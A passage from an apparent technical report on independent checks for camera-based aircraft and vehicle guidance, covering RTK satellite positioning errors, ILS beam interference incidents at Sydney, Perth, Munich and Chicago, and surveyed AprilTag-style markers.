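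Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested RTK under hard conditions, using one frequency and no earlier measurements. Receivers that track several frequencies continuously should make fewer errors, though continuous tracking can carry a wrong whole number from one second to the next. Better equipment does not eliminate these errors. In urban drives for *Modified RTK-GNSS for Challenging Environments*, some positions with very large errors still counted as fixed, and a commercial receiver produced runs of large errors.

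Raising the ratio threshold would reject more wrong fixes, but the test already rejects many correct ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a learned classifier, which cut the number of accepted wrong fixes from 305 to 79. This probably overstates the improvement, because they shuffled the recordings before dividing them, so the training data contained near-copies of the test data. On a complete drive that the classifier had not seen, the number fell only from 79 to 64. Using such a classifier would also add learned parts to a reference that otherwise has none.

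### Protection levels for RTK

A protection level for RTK has to cover the possibility that the whole numbers are wrong. *Fault-Free Protection Level Equation for CLAS PPP-RTK and Experimental Evaluations* splits the risk in two:

total risk = P(error exceeds level | right fix) × P(right fix) + P(error exceeds level | wrong fix) × P(wrong fix)

It then assumes, to be cautious, that a wrong fix always breaks the bound. If the permitted risk is 1 in 10 million and 2% of fixes are wrong, no protection level is large enough, because the second term alone exceeds the limit. Under the bell-curve formula above, fixing ten whole numbers would meet that limit only if each float value had a σ below about 0.09 wavelengths, less than half the value that gave 88%.

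*SS-RAIM-Based Integrity Architecture for CDGNSSs Against Satellite Measurement Faults* (2025) identifies the same difficulty for autonomous vehicles. A faulty range normally shifts a position smoothly, but with RTK it can also make the search settle on a different set of whole numbers, which makes the position jump. Its proposed architecture compares positions directly instead of checking only range residuals.

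Elsayed, El-Mowafy and colleagues (2025), in *A Combination of Classification Robust Adaptive Kalman Filter with PPP-RTK*, added artificial faults to a related method that takes its corrections from a network of stations. With up to four faults at once, the largest horizontal error was 6 millimetres. However, the phase faults ranged from 0.4 metres, just over two L1 wavelengths, to 20 metres, so they did not test a slip of a single wavelength, which is harder to spot.

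The base station needs checking too. A half-metre error in its entered coordinates shifts the reported position of every vehicle that uses it by half a metre, even when the fix is flawless. *Fault Detection in Real-Time Kinematic Positioning Using Multiple Reference Stations* explores using several stations to detect measurement faults that a single station would miss.

Protection levels work in cities for less precise positioning, but they are large. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) combined code measurements with motion sensors and tested the levels among tall buildings. All 1,241 valid levels covered the true error, which reached 56 metres. To cover that error, a level had to be about a hundred times the 0.57-metre limit for a car on a motorway. Even if the 1,241 results were independent, they would show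 only that fewer than about 1 in 400 levels fail, and aviation and driverless cars require far lower failure rates.

### Under the bridges of a Belgian canal

*Impact of RTK Augmentation and INS Integration on GNSS Positioning Accuracy* (Zhang, Billet and colleagues, 2026), a KU Leuven study, describes how a commercial RTK receiver with built-in motion sensors lost and regained its fix on a small research vessel. The receiver got its corrections over the mobile network, so a bridge could block the satellite signals, the corrections or both.

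The receiver had a fix for most of the trip but fell back to less accurate modes near and under the bridges, where motion sensors kept the position estimate updated. When the fix returned, the position jumped, by more than 1 metre at two of the three crossings the researchers analysed. The jumps were mainly along the direction of travel. Zhang, Billet and colleagues think the receiver was abruptly correcting errors that had built up under the bridge, but they had no independent record of the vessel's true path to confirm this.

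They also kept the equipment still at three points for about 200 seconds at a time, with and without RTK. The receiver's reported northward uncertainty averaged 6.67 millimetres with RTK and 1.44 metres without it. Without RTK and motion sensors, its northward position was off by 1.19 metres on average.

Those offsets are relative to reference points that nobody had surveyed. The researchers calculated the points by averaging the same RTK positions, so the test shows that the positions were steady, but not that they were correct. A wrong whole number that lasted for an entire stop would have shifted the reference point along with the measurements, and the scatter would still have been a few millimetres.

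The reported uncertainty was not always reliable either. In one run without RTK, it dropped sharply while the receiver reset its internal clock, with no sign that the position had improved. In another run, it rose correctly when the receiver went from a fixed to a float solution. The vessel followed its route in both runs, but the canal had enough room for errors of a metre.

Poor mobile coverage, like bridges, can cause a system to lose its RTK fix. Zhang, Billet and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Specht in which a system set to use RTK on inland waters spent 30 to 40% of the time in a less accurate differential mode for this reason. Positions in that mode are usually accurate to within a metre, which is not enough to check a camera to the nearest few decimetres.

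Zhang, Ress and colleagues (2026), in *An RTK-SLAM Dataset for Absolute Accuracy Evaluation in GNSS-Degraded Environments*, avoided the problem by surveying their checkpoints to better than 1 centimetre with a total station, an optical instrument that measures angles and distances. A receiver carried through a park and a construction site in Stuttgart had an RTK fix 40 to 54% of the time in the park and about a quarter of the time on the routes that went into a building. In the obstructed places, RTK alone was off by tens of metres.

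### A one-metre jump and a half-metre threshold

Suppose a vehicle loses its fix for 20 seconds, and the position estimated from its motion sensors drifts steadily sideways until it is 1 metre out. When the fix returns, the position jumps back to the right place. The camera is correct throughout, but with the 0.5-metre threshold from above, the comparison test reports a conflict from about 10 seconds into the outage until the fix returns. At ten checks a second, that is about 100 false alarms in a row, so waiting for several consecutive alarms would not filter them out.

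A jump can also start a conflict, if the receiver regains the signals but settles on the wrong whole numbers. The conflict then continues until the receiver drops the fix. Jumps along the track, like those on the canal, barely affect the cross-track test, but they would distort a check on the distance to a stop line.

One remedy is to set the threshold from the uncertainty that the receiver reports. With the canal figures, the threshold would be 0.5 metres during a fix and 7.2 metres without RTK. The wider threshold prevents the false alarms, but the test then misses any camera error smaller than several metres. The remedy also depends on the receiver promptly reporting its loss of accuracy.

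A simpler rule is to run the fine comparison only while the receiver's mode flag reads "fixed". *ForVis* (2026), a set of drone recordings, used the same rule to decide which satellite positions could serve as true positions. The rule worked over meadows and above the trees, but under the forest canopy the fix was intermittent, and the researchers could not tell whether the trees or the mobile connection caused this. The rule prevents the comparison whenever there is no fix, which was more than half the time in most of the tests above. It also accepts every wrong fix, because those carry the same flag.

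A hold-off time makes the monitor discard the reference for a set period after a fix returns, so that a brief wrong fix has time to clear. The more often the signal breaks, the more time the monitor spends without a reference. A car at 30 metres per second that passes under a bridge every kilometre, and loses its fix for 2 seconds each time, has no reference for 6% of the trip. A 10-second hold-off raises that to 36%.

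The monitor could also check for impossible movements. In its route-following runs, the vessel moved at 1 metre per second and received 20 positions a second, so each position should be about 5 centimetres from the last, and a 1-metre jump is obvious. After a jump, the monitor should treat both the old and new positions as unreliable until other evidence, such as wheel speeds, supports one of them. It should not automatically reject the new position, because after an outage the new position is often correct, and rejecting it would preserve the error.

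Checks that compare successive measurements also need unbroken signals. *Two stage GNSS outlier detection for factor graph optimization based GNSS-RTK/INS/odometer fusion* (2025) reports that buildings in dense streets interrupt tracking so often that its first stage, a check of this kind, stops working. A second stage then has to compare the returning signals with the movement measured since the last trusted position. This works only if that position was right and the motion sensors have not drifted too far.

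### Room in the lane and errors on the road

Reid and colleagues' 0.57-metre position limit applies to motorways. Local streets are narrower and have tighter bends, so the limit there is 0.29 metres after allowing for half a degree of heading error, and 95% of errors must be below 0.10 metres.

These figures are for position relative to the lane, so they have to cover errors in the map as well as in the satellite position. Independent errors add as squares, so if the map and the satellite position take equal shares of the 0.10 metres, each gets about 7 centimetres, which is less than half the error from miscounting by one wavelength. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Neish and Manning, 2022), a later budget for cars with a watching driver, allows 0.33 metres on local roads for position, heading and map errors together.

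*Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) calls the 2019 budget "far too restrictive", partly because it treats every lane line alike, although drifting over a line towards another car is worse than drifting onto an empty shoulder. This objection is fair for the outer lanes, but the budget also gives all the free space in the lane to position and heading error. A car that wanders 20 centimetres from its intended line even when it knows its position exactly would need a stricter limit.

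RTK errors in cities exceed the budget by so much that the dispute hardly matters. The SeA-RVINS test covered about 20 kilometres of Austin, half of it among tall buildings, and ran several programs on the same recordings. It measured total horizontal error, so the sideways error may be smaller.

| | 95% of errors below | Limit, or largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway budget | 0.20 m | 0.57 m |
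| Local street budget | 0.10 m | 0.29 m |
| RTKLIB-EX, RTK alone | 8.41 m | 58.6 m |
| GICI-RTK, RTK alone | 5.70 m | 177 m |
| *SeA-RVINS*, with cameras and motion sensors | 0.86–0.90 m | 1.6–2.9 m |

RTKLIB-EX was within 1 metre only 46% of the time and GICI-RTK 78%. SeA-RVINS did far better, but it uses a neural network to process camera images, so fog or glare could mislead both it and the camera controller. That makes it a poor choice of independent reference. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* cites a better result without cameras, in which network-corrected RTK and motion sensors kept errors under 0.2 metres in city streets with more than 96% availability. That accuracy is close to the motorway requirement for typical errors, but the system can be without a position for up to 2.4 minutes an hour, and the result does not show how large the rare errors are.

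Motorways have a more open sky, but their mobile coverage can be patchy. Bot Auto, which is developing driverless lorries, uses satellite positioning only to start its localisation system, then matches laser scans to a map. In *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) draw on more than a million kilometres of road tests and explain that satellite positioning often had sporadic failures because RTK coverage and mobile service were limited. The paper gives no error figures for RTK, but Bot Auto's decision not to depend on it, despite having the equipment on board, is useful evidence.

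An airfield is a much better place for RTK. Most of a runway has a clear view of the sky, the airport can operate its own base station and radio link, and the aircraft has metres of margin. A monitor there could treat RTK as accurate to, say, half a metre instead of a centimetre, which would allow for a fix wrong by one or two wavelengths. Conditions close to hangars and terminals are more like those in a city.

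### The storm of May 2024

A geomagnetic storm can disrupt RTK positioning even under a clear sky. The storm of 10 and 11 May 2024 was the first since 2003 to reach the top of the five-level scale used by NOAA, the US weather agency. It came during planting season in the American Midwest, where many tractors steer by RTK. Farmers lost accurate guidance, and some stopped planting. Landmark Implement, a John Deere dealer, warned customers that rows planted during the storm might not match the recorded guidance lines.

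RTK assumes that the atmosphere delays a signal by the same amount on its way to the vehicle and to the base station. This is nearly true on a quiet day, when the delay might change by 2 millimetres per kilometre. With a base 10 kilometres away, the error is then 2 centimetres, a small part of a wavelength. If a storm raises the change to 50 millimetres per kilometre, the error grows to half a metre, more than two and a half wavelengths. The search for the whole numbers of wavelengths may then fail or give the wrong ones.

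*A quantile-based composite ionospheric disturbance estimator for RTK positioning reliability* compared RTK performance with an index of ionospheric disturbance. Once the index passed about 0.3 to 0.4, the share of positions with a fix dropped rapidly, and at high levels it approached zero. Horizontal errors also grew. A monitor could use a similar index to stop relying on RTK before the fixes begin to fail.

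The storm does not affect the camera, so a camera controller that was working well would keep working well. But every vehicle in the region could lose its reference at the same time. If each monitor responds by braking to a stop, a fault that would be a nuisance for one aircraft could block an entire airport. A storm could also cause a longer-lasting error, as with the farmers' misplaced rows, because a centreline surveyed during the storm would stay wrong in the database after satellite positioning had recovered.

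## What can an instrument landing system tell a monitor, and when does it mislead?

An instrument landing system (ILS) gives a monitor a reference that does not depend on satellites. Its radio beams travel from antennas at the runway to the aircraft without passing through the ionosphere, so a geomagnetic storm like the one in May 2024 does not affect them. But aircraft and vehicles near the antennas can distort the beams, and the equipment that checks the beams often fails to detect the distortion.

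### Two tones and the difference between them

The localiser, which gives sideways guidance, is a row of antennas beyond the far end of the runway. It transmits a radio wave whose strength varies at two rates, 90 and 150 times a second. For an approaching pilot, the 90 Hz tone is stronger to the left of the centreline and the 150 Hz tone is stronger to the right. The receiver measures how deeply each tone modulates the wave and subtracts the smaller depth from the larger:

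difference in depth of modulation (DDM) = depth of stronger tone − depth of weaker tone

On the centreline, the 90 Hz and 150 Hz tones each have a modulation depth of 20%, so the difference in depth of modulation (DDM) is zero. If the aircraft moves right until the 150 Hz tone has a depth of 24% and the 90 Hz tone 16%, the DDM is 0.08. This moves the cockpit needle about halfway to its stop, which it reaches at a DDM of 0.155. Both tones travel on the same wave, so the reading stays the same when the signal weakens with distance.

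The glideslope works the same way vertically. Its antenna stands beside the runway, and the two tones are equally strong along a line that normally rises at 3 degrees. The 150 Hz tone is stronger below that line and the 90 Hz tone is stronger above it. Full deflection nominally corresponds to about 0.7 degrees above or below the line.

### From angle to metres

The localiser reading is an angle measured at the antenna, and engineers fix its scale in metres at one place, the runway threshold. ICAO's *Annex 10*, the international standard, puts the edge of the localiser's course sector at a DDM of 0.155. The version adopted by the Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka (2021) sets the sensitivity at the threshold to 0.00145 DDM per metre. Dividing 0.155 by 0.00145 gives 107 metres from the centreline to full deflection. The same document gives the sector a nominal width of 210 metres (700 feet),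 or 105 metres on each side. The small difference comes from rounding feet to metres. US regulations for a related microwave landing system, published in the eCFR, use the same sensitivity.

Suppose a runway is 3,000 metres long and the localiser antenna stands 300 metres beyond its far end. The antenna is then 3,300 metres from the threshold, and full deflection is an angle of 1.8 degrees. At any other point,

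full deflection in metres = 105 × distance to the antenna ÷ 3,300

| Aircraft's position | Full deflection | Needle at one tenth of full deflection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km before the threshold | 423 m | 42 m off the centreline |
| 2 km before the threshold | 169 m | 17 m |
| Over the threshold | 105 m | 10.5 m |
| Halfway along the runway | 57 m | 5.7 m |
| Far end of the runway | 9.5 m | 1.0 m |

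Munich airport moved a localiser from 350 to 1,000 metres beyond the end of a 4,000-metre runway. By this geometry, the whole sector has to narrow from 2.77 to 2.41 degrees to keep full deflection at 105 metres at the threshold. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, gives the same reduction of 0.36 degrees in its 2018 report on an incident there.

A monitor needs the distance to the antenna to convert the reading into metres, but a rough figure is enough during the approach. At the threshold in the example, a distance error of 100 metres changes the result by 3%, or 0.3 metres for an aircraft 10 metres off the line. The monitor could also convert the camera's position into an angle at the antenna and compare the two angles. The vertical comparison requires the position of the aircraft's receiving antenna. According to *Flight below lowest safe altitude involving Boeing 747, N416MC*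 (2017), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, these antennas are on the landing gear doors of the Boeing 747 and 777 but in the nose of the 757 and 767.

Even a localiser that is working properly is a coarse reference at long range. The standard limits bends in a Category I localiser's beam to a DDM of 0.031 at 7.5 kilometres from the threshold, for 95% of the time, which is 69 metres on the example runway. The limit tightens to 13 metres at about 1 kilometre and 10 metres at the threshold. A Category I beam, like a satellite position, can therefore show that a camera controller has lined up with a parallel taxiway, but not that it is a few metres off.

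### How the ground equipment checks itself

Equipment at the airport monitors the transmissions continuously. The BFU describes three kinds of monitor. Sensors in the antenna array measure the outgoing signals, a near-field receiver stands a short distance in front of the antennas, and a far-field receiver stands some kilometres away, often among the approach lights. Only Category II and III operations require the far-field receiver. When the equipment detects a fault, it switches to a backup transmitter or shuts the system down. The guidance must also stop if the monitor itself fails.

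The category determines the decision height (how low a pilot may descend before seeing the runway) and how quickly faulty guidance must stop. The table combines the German landing categories from the BFU report with the international limits for the transmitters.

| Category | Lowest decision height | Lowest visibility along the runway | Localiser shift that triggers action | Longest localiser fault | Longest glideslope fault |
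|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 ft | 550 m | 10.5 m | 10 s | 6 s |
| II | 100 ft | 300 m | 7.5 m | 5 s | 2 s |
| III | None in some subcategories | 200 m, 75 m or no minimum | 6 m | 2 s | 2 s |

The shifts apply at the runway threshold, and the times are the ILS equivalent of the time to alert. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft covers 700 metres in the ten seconds allowed for a Category I localiser and 140 metres in the two seconds allowed for Category III.

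For Categories II and III, the integrity requirement limits the chance that the localiser transmits false guidance during a landing to 1 in 2 billion. This figure does not include anything that happens to the signal on its way to the aircraft, so a monitor cannot use it as the chance that the received position is wrong.

Transport Canada warns that failed elements in a localiser array can also create false courses more than 8 degrees from the centreline that the ground monitors do not detect. A centred needle therefore does not prove that the aircraft is near the centreline. Pilots have to confirm the aircraft's position from their heading and another navigation aid, and an automatic monitor should do the same.

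### Why the monitors miss reflections

A large aircraft near the antenna can reflect part of the beam. The reflected signal left the antenna in a different direction, so its tones have a different balance from those in the direct signal. The receiver measures the sum of the two signals.

Suppose an aircraft is exactly on the centreline over the threshold and receives a reflection one tenth as strong as the direct signal. If the reflection comes from the edge of the course sector, where the DDM is 0.155, the combined signal has a DDM of about 0.015, and the receiver shows the aircraft about 10 metres off the centreline. The error is to the left or right depending on whether the two waves arrive in step. This changes as either aircraft moves, so the beam seems to swing from side to side.

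The sensors in the antenna array cannot detect this error, because the transmitter is working correctly. A near-field or far-field receiver detects it only if the reflection also reaches that receiver and lasts long enough. The signal may be clean at the far-field receiver but badly distorted at an aircraft several kilometres away.

Airports therefore define a critical area around each antenna and keep aircraft and vehicles out of it in poor weather. A larger sensitive area surrounds the critical area and matters mainly for automatic landings and the lowest-visibility approaches. In better weather, controllers can let aircraft taxi through both areas to keep traffic moving.

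### Sydney, 10 September 2025

The ATSB's *Descent below glideslope involving Boeing 767, VH-XQU, near Sydney Airport* (2026) describes how two taxiing aircraft disturbed a glideslope signal. The three pilots of a Tasman Cargo Airlines freighter arriving from Hong Kong had told air traffic control that they planned a practice automatic landing on runway 16R. The freighter was in cloud, with all three autopilots engaged.

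The critical area for that glideslope is 600 metres long and 145 metres wide, and it includes A1, a holding point where aircraft wait to enter the runway. An Airbus A380 was waiting there. At 15:19, controllers cleared it onto the runway, and a second A380 moved up to take its place.

The 767 was then at about 4,000 feet, slightly below the glideslope and waiting to intercept it. Boeing's analysis found that the received beam had begun to bend about 29 kilometres from the runway and dropped as much as 300 feet below its proper path. At 15:19:18, the autopilot locked on to this false beam too early. Two seconds later, the nose began to drop from 4 degrees above the horizon to about 2 degrees below it. Over the next 1.5 nautical miles, the beam swung from as much as 350 feet below its proper position to 400 feet above it.

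These large distances correspond to small angles. At 12 nautical miles, for example, 300 feet is 0.24 degrees, or a third of full deflection. The 767 was also far from the runway. The international standard requires glideslope coverage only to 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres), which is a good reason for a monitor to give the glideslope little weight beyond that distance.

The first alerts appeared at 15:19:35, about 15 seconds after the nose began to drop. The crew saw an autopilot caution and a line through the glideslope mode on their displays. They recognised that the aircraft was no longer following the glideslope, but they thought they had enough height to discuss a localiser-only approach. The autopilots stayed engaged for about another minute, while the aircraft descended at about 1,650 feet per minute. The relief pilot called out the required heights and told the others they were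 too low.

At 15:20:33, the descent set off a minimum safe altitude warning on the controller's screen. Nine seconds later, before the controller's alert reached the crew, the first officer disconnected the autopilots. The 767 levelled off at 1,700 feet, about 1,000 feet below the glideslope and 16 kilometres from the runway. It then descended another 150 feet before the crew started to go around.

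On the second approach, the crew used only the localiser and landed normally, and the glideslope appeared to be working again. Maintenance staff tested the aircraft's ILS equipment and found it serviceable. The captain asked air traffic control whether a vehicle or aircraft could have caused interference, and they said no, but the radar and flight data later showed the two A380s in the critical area.

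All three pilots had believed that controllers were protecting the area. Two of them thought their request for an automatic landing would ensure this, but under Australian rules such a request doesn't require controllers to protect the area. The rules require protection only when the cloud ceiling is at or below 600 feet or visibility is 2,000 metres or less, and only while the arriving aircraft is within about 4 nautical miles of the runway.

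Poor weather would probably not have prevented the incident, because the 767 was more than 8 nautical miles out throughout the descent. Airservices Australia, the air traffic services provider, said in the ATSB's 2017 report that aircraft more than 4 nautical miles out would always experience significant interference, whichever holding point the departing traffic used. The report also describes three similar descents by Boeing 747s at Sydney in February and March 2017.

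The operator then asked its crews to report suspected interference on this runway, and they reported nine more cases between 1 November 2025 and 13 March 2026, about one every two weeks. In each case, the ATSB found an aircraft waiting at A1 or moving from it onto the runway. The ATSB does not say how many approaches the crews flew, so we cannot calculate what share had suspected interference. Airservices received no reports from other operators between January 2025 and January 2026, but Australian rules do not require crews to report glideslope interference, so this is weak evidence that those operators had none.

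### The mode that rides through interference

The 767's autopilot detected that something was wrong with the beam. When a Boeing autopilot of this type detects an unstable ILS signal, it stops following the signal and switches to an attitude-stabilising mode that uses the inertial sensors to hold the aircraft steady. Most interference lasts only a few seconds, and without this mode the autopilot would follow the beam as it swung. If the signal recovers and the aircraft is still close enough to the path, the autopilot resumes following the signal.

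In Sydney, the autopilot had already pitched the nose down towards the false beam when the mode took over, so the aircraft kept descending steeply. By the time the beam recovered, the aircraft was probably too far below it for the autopilot to recapture it. The mode itself did not limit how far the aircraft could go from the correct path.

The alert is deliberately delayed to avoid nuisance alerts. For glideslope interference above 200 feet, the crew gets no direct indication until the mode has been active for 15 seconds, and for the localiser the delay is 20 seconds. As with waiting for several alarms in a row, the drawback is a later warning. At 1,650 feet per minute, an aircraft descends about 410 feet in 15 seconds.

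Boeing plans to release new 767 software in 2027 that will limit the descent angle in this mode to between 0 and 3.25 degrees. At a ground speed of 200 knots, an aircraft descending at 3.25 degrees would lose about 1,150 feet per minute, only about 90 feet more than on the normal 3-degree path. The software will also disconnect the autopilot if the mode persists and the aircraft is above 500 feet. Both changes would suit any fallback that must hold a course without a reference, because they limit the error and the time it has to grow.

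A brief disturbance can have a similar effect. The ATSB's *Flight below minimum altitude involving Boeing 787, registered 9V-OJC* (2020) describes an approach to Perth in December 2015 during which the glideslope signal was disturbed for three seconds, probably by a taxiing Boeing 737. The autopilot captured the beam too early and entered the same mode. The crew disconnected the autopilot soon after the alerts should have appeared, but they kept following guidance on their displays that no longer came from the glideslope. The aircraft descended to 590 feet where the glideslope was at 1,160 feet.

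A monitor that uses the autopilot's guidance as its reference could make the same mistake as the Perth crew. The monitor should instead read the receiver's raw deviation and check separately whether the autopilot is still using it.

### Distortion close to touchdown

A crew that meets a false beam high on the approach has time to recover. At Munich on 3 November 2011, however, the interference came in the last seconds of a Boeing 777's automatic landing. A smaller jet taking off ahead of it had started from partway along the runway and climbed slowly, so it passed unusually low in front of the localiser antenna.

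The localiser readings became irregular when the 777 was about 110 feet above the ground. At about 30 feet, they began to show a growing deviation to the right, and the autopilot steered left. The aircraft touched down on its left wheels and left the runway 13 seconds after the deviation began to grow. It rolled through the grass, crossed the runway and stopped on the other side, and nobody was hurt.

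The 777 had three localiser receivers, and all three recorded the same false signal, so comparing them could not reveal the error. Five copies of TaxiNet could likewise output the same wrong position. Neither the near-field nor the far-field monitor on the ground registered a fault, which the BFU attributes to how brief the interference was.

The captain apparently tried to go around, but pressed the button just as the left wheels touched the runway, when the aircraft had already disabled the automatic go-around. The autopilot stayed engaged and opposed the pilots' attempts to steer right until they pushed the rudder pedals hard enough to disconnect it. A monitor whose fallback is a go-around therefore has to act before touchdown, or have another fallback for the runway.

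A similar incident involved a China Airlines 747 freighter at Chicago on 21 June 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2022), flight 5148 drifted left during an automatic landing and touched down with its left wheels on the grass beside the runway. The wheels cut deep ruts and the aircraft damaged a windsock before the crew went around and landed safely on another runway.

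A regional jet had just taken off and was still above the localiser's critical area. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, modelled the jet's reflections of the localiser signal and found a deviation that began a quarter of a mile before the threshold and would have steered an aircraft left during an automatic landing. The engineer who ran the model was 90% confident that the departing jet had caused it. The model could not simulate an aircraft directly over the antenna, so the engineer placed the jet 2,800 feet away.

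Air traffic controllers at Chicago were protecting the critical area at the time, as the weather required. But the rule covered vehicles and taxiing aircraft and exempted aircraft that had just landed or taken off. A monitor that only checked whether protection was in force would have accepted the localiser signal.

### Clear weather and an unprotected beam

Air traffic controllers protect an ILS from interference mainly when pilots cannot see the runway. In clear weather, a camera-based controller may therefore be working at its best while the ILS beam is open to interference.

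| Landing | When the local rules require protection | Weather at the time | Protection in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perth 2015 | Ceiling of 600 ft or less, or visibility of 2 km or less | A few clouds at 3,000 ft, visibility over 10 km | No |
| Sydney 2025 | Same | Ceiling 3,000 ft, visibility 5 km | No |
| Munich 2011 | Ceiling of 200 ft or less, or runway visibility of 600 m or less | Ceiling 300 ft, visibility 2 km | Not against departing aircraft |
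| Chicago 2018 | Ceiling below 800 ft, or visibility below 2 miles | Ceiling 600 ft, visibility 2.5 miles | Yes, except against aircraft landing or taking off |

The Perth crew could see the runway during the approach. The approach-path lights beside it were all red, meaning the aircraft was much too low, and seeing them helped the crew decide to go around. A working camera controller could also have judged the height correctly, and a monitor that used the glideslope to overrule it would have made matters worse.

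The 2017 ATSB report also describes an automatic landing at Sydney in August 2015. A Boeing 787 was about 100 feet above the ground in clear conditions when a departing Airbus A330 disturbed the localiser signal. The 787's crew knew the area was unprotected and were ready for interference, so they disconnected the autopilot and landed by hand. They overruled the ILS based on what they could see, whereas a simple camera monitor would treat the ILS as correct.

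In these conditions, a conflict between the camera and the ILS is weak evidence that the camera is wrong. As with a doubtful satellite position, going around is safer than steering by the beam.

The monitor can test the beam before using it by comparing height with distance, as Boeing advises pilots to do. A 3-degree path rises about 300 feet for each nautical mile from the runway. At 8.6 nautical miles, that is about 2,600 feet above the touchdown point, so the 767's 1,700 feet was clearly too low. The check needs only an altimeter and a distance reading, and neither is affected when a taxiing aircraft distorts the beam.

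Inertial sensors give the monitor a quicker test. At 200 knots, the 767 would have taken 27 seconds to cover the 1.5 nautical miles in which the beam swung through 750 feet. To produce the same change on a steady beam, an aircraft would have to climb or descend relative to the beam at almost 1,700 feet per minute, and the inertial sensors would show whether it had. Like other checks for impossible movements, this one can miss slow changes.

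A monitor could also look for the cause of the interference. In all nine of the later cases, the ATSB used publicly available flight data to identify the aircraft at A1. An onboard monitor with similar data could give the ILS less weight whenever a large aircraft is in the critical area or taking off ahead.

### Using an ILS to measure a camera

Engineers could test a landing camera by recording its position estimates alongside ILS readings on ordinary flights, but errors in the ILS beam would limit the accuracy of the test. A Category I localiser can be misaligned by up to about 10 metres at the threshold and still meet the standard. If the camera and the ILS differ by 5 metres there, the beam may account for the whole difference.

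Repeated landings would help engineers separate the errors. A misaligned localiser shifts every comparison on that runway by the same angle, in any light. A camera error caused by shadows or glare should vary with the time of day and the weather. Interference from another aircraft should appear only when there is traffic near the antenna. Engineers would need to record that traffic, or they could mistake a reflected radio signal for a camera error.

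A more accurate reference avoids much of this work. The C2Land project paired its cameras with augmented satellite positions instead of an ILS. Satellite positions have their own errors, but a taxiing A380 does not distort them for an aircraft 20 kilometres away, as it can an ILS signal.

### Runways and taxiways without guidance

Many runways have no ILS, especially at smaller airfields. The FAA's *Section 1. Navigation Aids* describes a backup network for the mainland United States that keeps an airport with an ILS or an older type of radio beacon approach within 100 nautical miles of any aircraft. The network helps a pilot who has lost satellite navigation find somewhere to land, but a monitor still has no ILS signal to check against on an approach to a runway without one.

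A runway with an ILS at each end may not have both available at the same time. If the two would interfere harmfully with each other, the standard requires an interlock so that only the localiser for the landing direction in use transmits.

On the ground, the glideslope can't be used to check cross-track error, and the localiser marks only the runway centreline. On the example runway, the localiser needle reaches full deflection 105 metres from the centreline at the threshold, and at smaller distances further along the runway. On a parallel taxiway 180 metres away, an aircraft's needle would therefore stay at full deflection along the whole runway. The monitor could determine which side of the runway the aircraft was on, but not whether it was about to leave the taxiway.

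An aircraft taxiing on the runway, like the one TaxiNet steered, could use a localiser to check roughly whether it is staying within the runway's edges. The standard specifies a minimum signal along the length of the runway only for Category III. Such a localiser may be misaligned by 3 metres at the threshold, which is equivalent to 1.6 metres halfway along the example runway and exceeds the 1.5 metres that Boeing wanted. The ground monitors need not act until the misalignment reaches 6 metres at the threshold, or 3.3 metres at the halfway point. A localiser within these limits is still accurate enough to detect an aircraft heading for the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway, provided no other aircraft is distorting the beam.

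## Can markers and surveyed points check what a camera reports?

An ILS gives no guidance on taxiways, but an airport could put printed markers along them. A marker is a square with a black-and-white code that conventional software can find in a camera image. If surveyors have measured the marker's position, the software can work out where the camera is. AprilTag and ArUco are two widely used families of markers. The main drawback of markers as a reference is that only a camera can read them, and it is often the same camera that supplies the network's images.

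*Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023), which covers landing sites for air taxis, chooses painted markers at surveyed positions because they provide extra measurements for integrity checks and usually cost little. *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026), which presents a landing system for drones, calls markers restrictive outside controlled places because someone has to install them and because obstructions and poor light can make them hard to read. An airfield is a controlled place, so the need to install markers matters less there.

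### Reading a marker without learning

Olson's *AprilTag* describes how software finds possible markers in an image. The software measures how the brightness changes at every pixel and groups neighbouring pixels where it changes in a similar direction. It fits a straight line to each group, then looks for four lines that join up around a darker interior. This search is deliberately loose, so it also picks up shapes that are not markers, such as a single dark cell inside a marker's own pattern.

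The software uses the code inside the square to tell real markers from other candidates. From the four corners, it calculates where each cell of the code should appear in the image. It classifies each cell as black or white by comparing it with the marker's own black and white borders, which reduces the effect of uneven lighting. It then looks for the resulting pattern in a list of valid codes.

The Hamming distance between two valid codes is the number of cells in which they differ. In the 36h10 family, each code has 36 cells and a Hamming distance of at least 10 from every other code, however the marker is rotated. If dirt or glare changes up to four cells, the pattern is still closer to the right code than to any other, so the software can correct the error.

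Correcting errors also makes it easier for a random pattern to pass as a marker. Allowing four corrections instead of none raises the number of patterns that match each code from 1 to 66,712. Olson estimates that a random pattern would pass about once in 1,300 tries with four corrections, compared with once in 2.4 million with one correction.

Small codes are riskier because 16 cells allow only 65,536 patterns, so everyday scenes can easily match a code. *TopoTag* (2019) reports 49,321 false detections for AprilTag's 16-cell family in photographs that contained no markers. *LFTag* (2020) reports a single false detection for its own design in 266,995 such photographs. According to Olson, a camera can read a 16-cell marker only about 25% farther away than a 36-cell one. For a monitor, that gain is too small to justify the added risk of false detections. The monitor can also ignore any code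 the survey does not list for that part of the airfield.

### From four corners to a position

The marker's size in the image gives its distance:

distance = focal length in pixels × marker width ÷ width in the image

A marker 0.5 metres wide spans 25 pixels at 20 metres if the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels. If the software measures 24 pixels instead, it calculates a distance of 20.8 metres, an error of about 0.8 metres. Olson's method is usually more accurate because it fits lines to many pixels along the marker's edges and locates each corner where two of these lines cross. An error of a tenth of a pixel would change the distance by 8 centimetres.

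Cross-track error depends mainly on the viewing angle. Suppose the marker stands on the extended centreline and faces straight along it. The viewing angle is then the angle between the centreline and the line from the marker to the camera:

cross-track error = distance × sin(viewing angle)

The software works out this angle from the marker's apparent shape, because a square seen from one side looks narrower and its nearer edge looks taller. The table shows how errors grow with distance.

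| Distance | Marker's width in the image | Range error from 1 pixel of width | Cross-track error from 1 degree of angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 100 pixels | 0.05 m | 0.09 m |
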